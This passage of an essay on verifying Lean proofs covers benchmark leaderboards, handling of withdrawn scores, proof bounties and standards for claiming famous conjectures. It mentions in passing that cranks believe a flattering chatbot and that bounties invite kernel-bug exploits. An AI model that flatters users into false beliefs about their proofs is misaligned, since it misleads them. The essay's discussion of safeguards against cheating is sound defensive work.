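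LeanEval stores an encrypted copy of every submission and, by default, publishes the accepted ones two months later under an open licence. Entrants with a private repository can keep their proof private, and the leaderboard then shows the result and marks the solution as withheld. They can change this setting once, from private to public.

Letting entrants withhold proofs from the public but not from the organisers seems the best arrangement for a commercial field, because the organisers can recheck a withheld proof if somebody finds a kernel bug. Outsiders still have to trust the organisers' verdict. A leaderboard could reduce this dependence by letting readers filter out solutions whose proofs are withheld.

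### When a score turns out to be wrong

In April 2026, successes on lean-eval were "sticky", meaning that once the system had recorded a solution, nobody would modify or remove the record, even if the same person's later submission failed. This makes sense for ordinary failures, because a proof that was valid in April is still valid in October, even if it doesn't compile with the latest Mathlib.

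Read literally, though, the rule would also preserve a false pass. The README doesn't cover what should happen if a kernel bug or a faulty statement undermines a recorded success. The records do contain what a recheck would need, including the exact benchmark and submission versions.

If a recheck fails because the proof exploited a fault, the organisers can remove the entry from the ranking but keep it in a permanent log, marked as withdrawn, with the reason. If the statement was wrong, a different label is appropriate, because the entrant may have done nothing improper. Deleting entries would hide how often rechecks fail, and that frequency is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust the other scores.

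Organisers should announce this policy before they need it, but PutnamBench's main page has no rule on withdrawals.

### Bounties

These decisions are harder to reverse when money is involved. In November 2024, Vadim Fomin proposed a blockchain system that would automatically reward anyone who proved a listed theorem in Lean. Violeta Hernández recalled in the thread on unsolved problems that people on the Lean chat immediately thought of many ways to cheat it.

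Mario Carneiro objected that Lean wasn't designed for this, and that cash rewards would encourage people to find and use exploits. Voss thought this might not be entirely bad. A prize gives people a reason to look for bugs, but the sponsor benefits only if they report what they find. Someone who can use a kernel bug to collect the theorem's prize has little reason to report the bug unless reporting it earns a separate reward.

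Proof bounties don't seem to have a standard set of rules. At a minimum, the sponsor should publish the challenge file, the permitted axioms, and the kernels that must accept the proof, and say who gets paid if the statement turns out to be wrong. A waiting period before payment would also help, because it gives other people time to recheck the proof, and an automatic payment on a blockchain usually can't be reversed.

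### Claiming an open problem

People also use Lean to support claims outside competitions. By December 2025, Rute saw amateurs, professional mathematicians and AI developers doing this without an agreed standard for a convincing Lean proof of a famous conjecture. Rute proposed that every claim start from a challenge file that states the conjecture, imports only Mathlib and works with Comparator.

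A project in that form could contain these files:

```
Challenge.lean       the conjecture, with sorry in place of the proof
Solution.lean        the same statement, with the proof
config.json          theorem names and permitted axioms
lean-toolchain       the Lean version
lake-manifest.json   the exact versions of Mathlib and other libraries
```

A sceptical reader then has to understand the challenge, look at the permitted axioms and run Comparator, but can ignore `Solution.lean`, however long it is.

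It helps if someone other than the claimant wrote the challenge, preferably before the proof existed. This is easy for a few famous problems. Mathlib already defines `RiemannHypothesis`, and Elliot Glazer imagined a website with a single text box that would accept a proof of it or show what was wrong.

Most conjectures need more preparation. Joseph Myers noted that Formal Conjectures relied on over 4,000 lines of supporting code outside Mathlib. Anyone reading a statement has to trust the parts of that code it uses. Yaël Dillies, whom Google DeepMind was paying to work on this, planned to move material into Mathlib, where more people would examine and use it. Myers wanted definitions to come with enough basic theorems to show that they mean what they should.

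Rute would not completely rule out extra axioms. A proof might depend on an earlier result that is well established but too hard to formalise, and an axiom at least makes that dependence visible. But Rute thought each extra axiom made a proof "twice as hard to trust". Anyone who needs one should put it in the challenge, where readers will see it before the claim of success.

Kevin Buzzard doubted that guidance would help with cranks, because they won't read it and will believe a flattering chatbot instead. Chris Henson agreed that this was a social problem but still saw value in one standard, fairly easy tool. Referees and journalists probably benefit most, since they can ask for a Comparator-ready project before spending time on the argument.

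Timothy Chow pointed out that the approach works much better for well-known conjectures than for an arbitrary lemma in a preprint. Many people know the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but the referee may be the only person who ever compares an obscure lemma's Lean statement with the paper, and may not know Lean.

Even a well-known problem can be formalized incorrectly. Harmonic's Aristotle produced a valid proof of a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 on its own. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount, the formal statement was weaker than the one Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. The formal statement of Problem 480 had m ≠ 0 where it should have had n ≠ 0. When a short proof settles a problem that has been open for decades, a misstatement in the challenge file is the first explanation to check.
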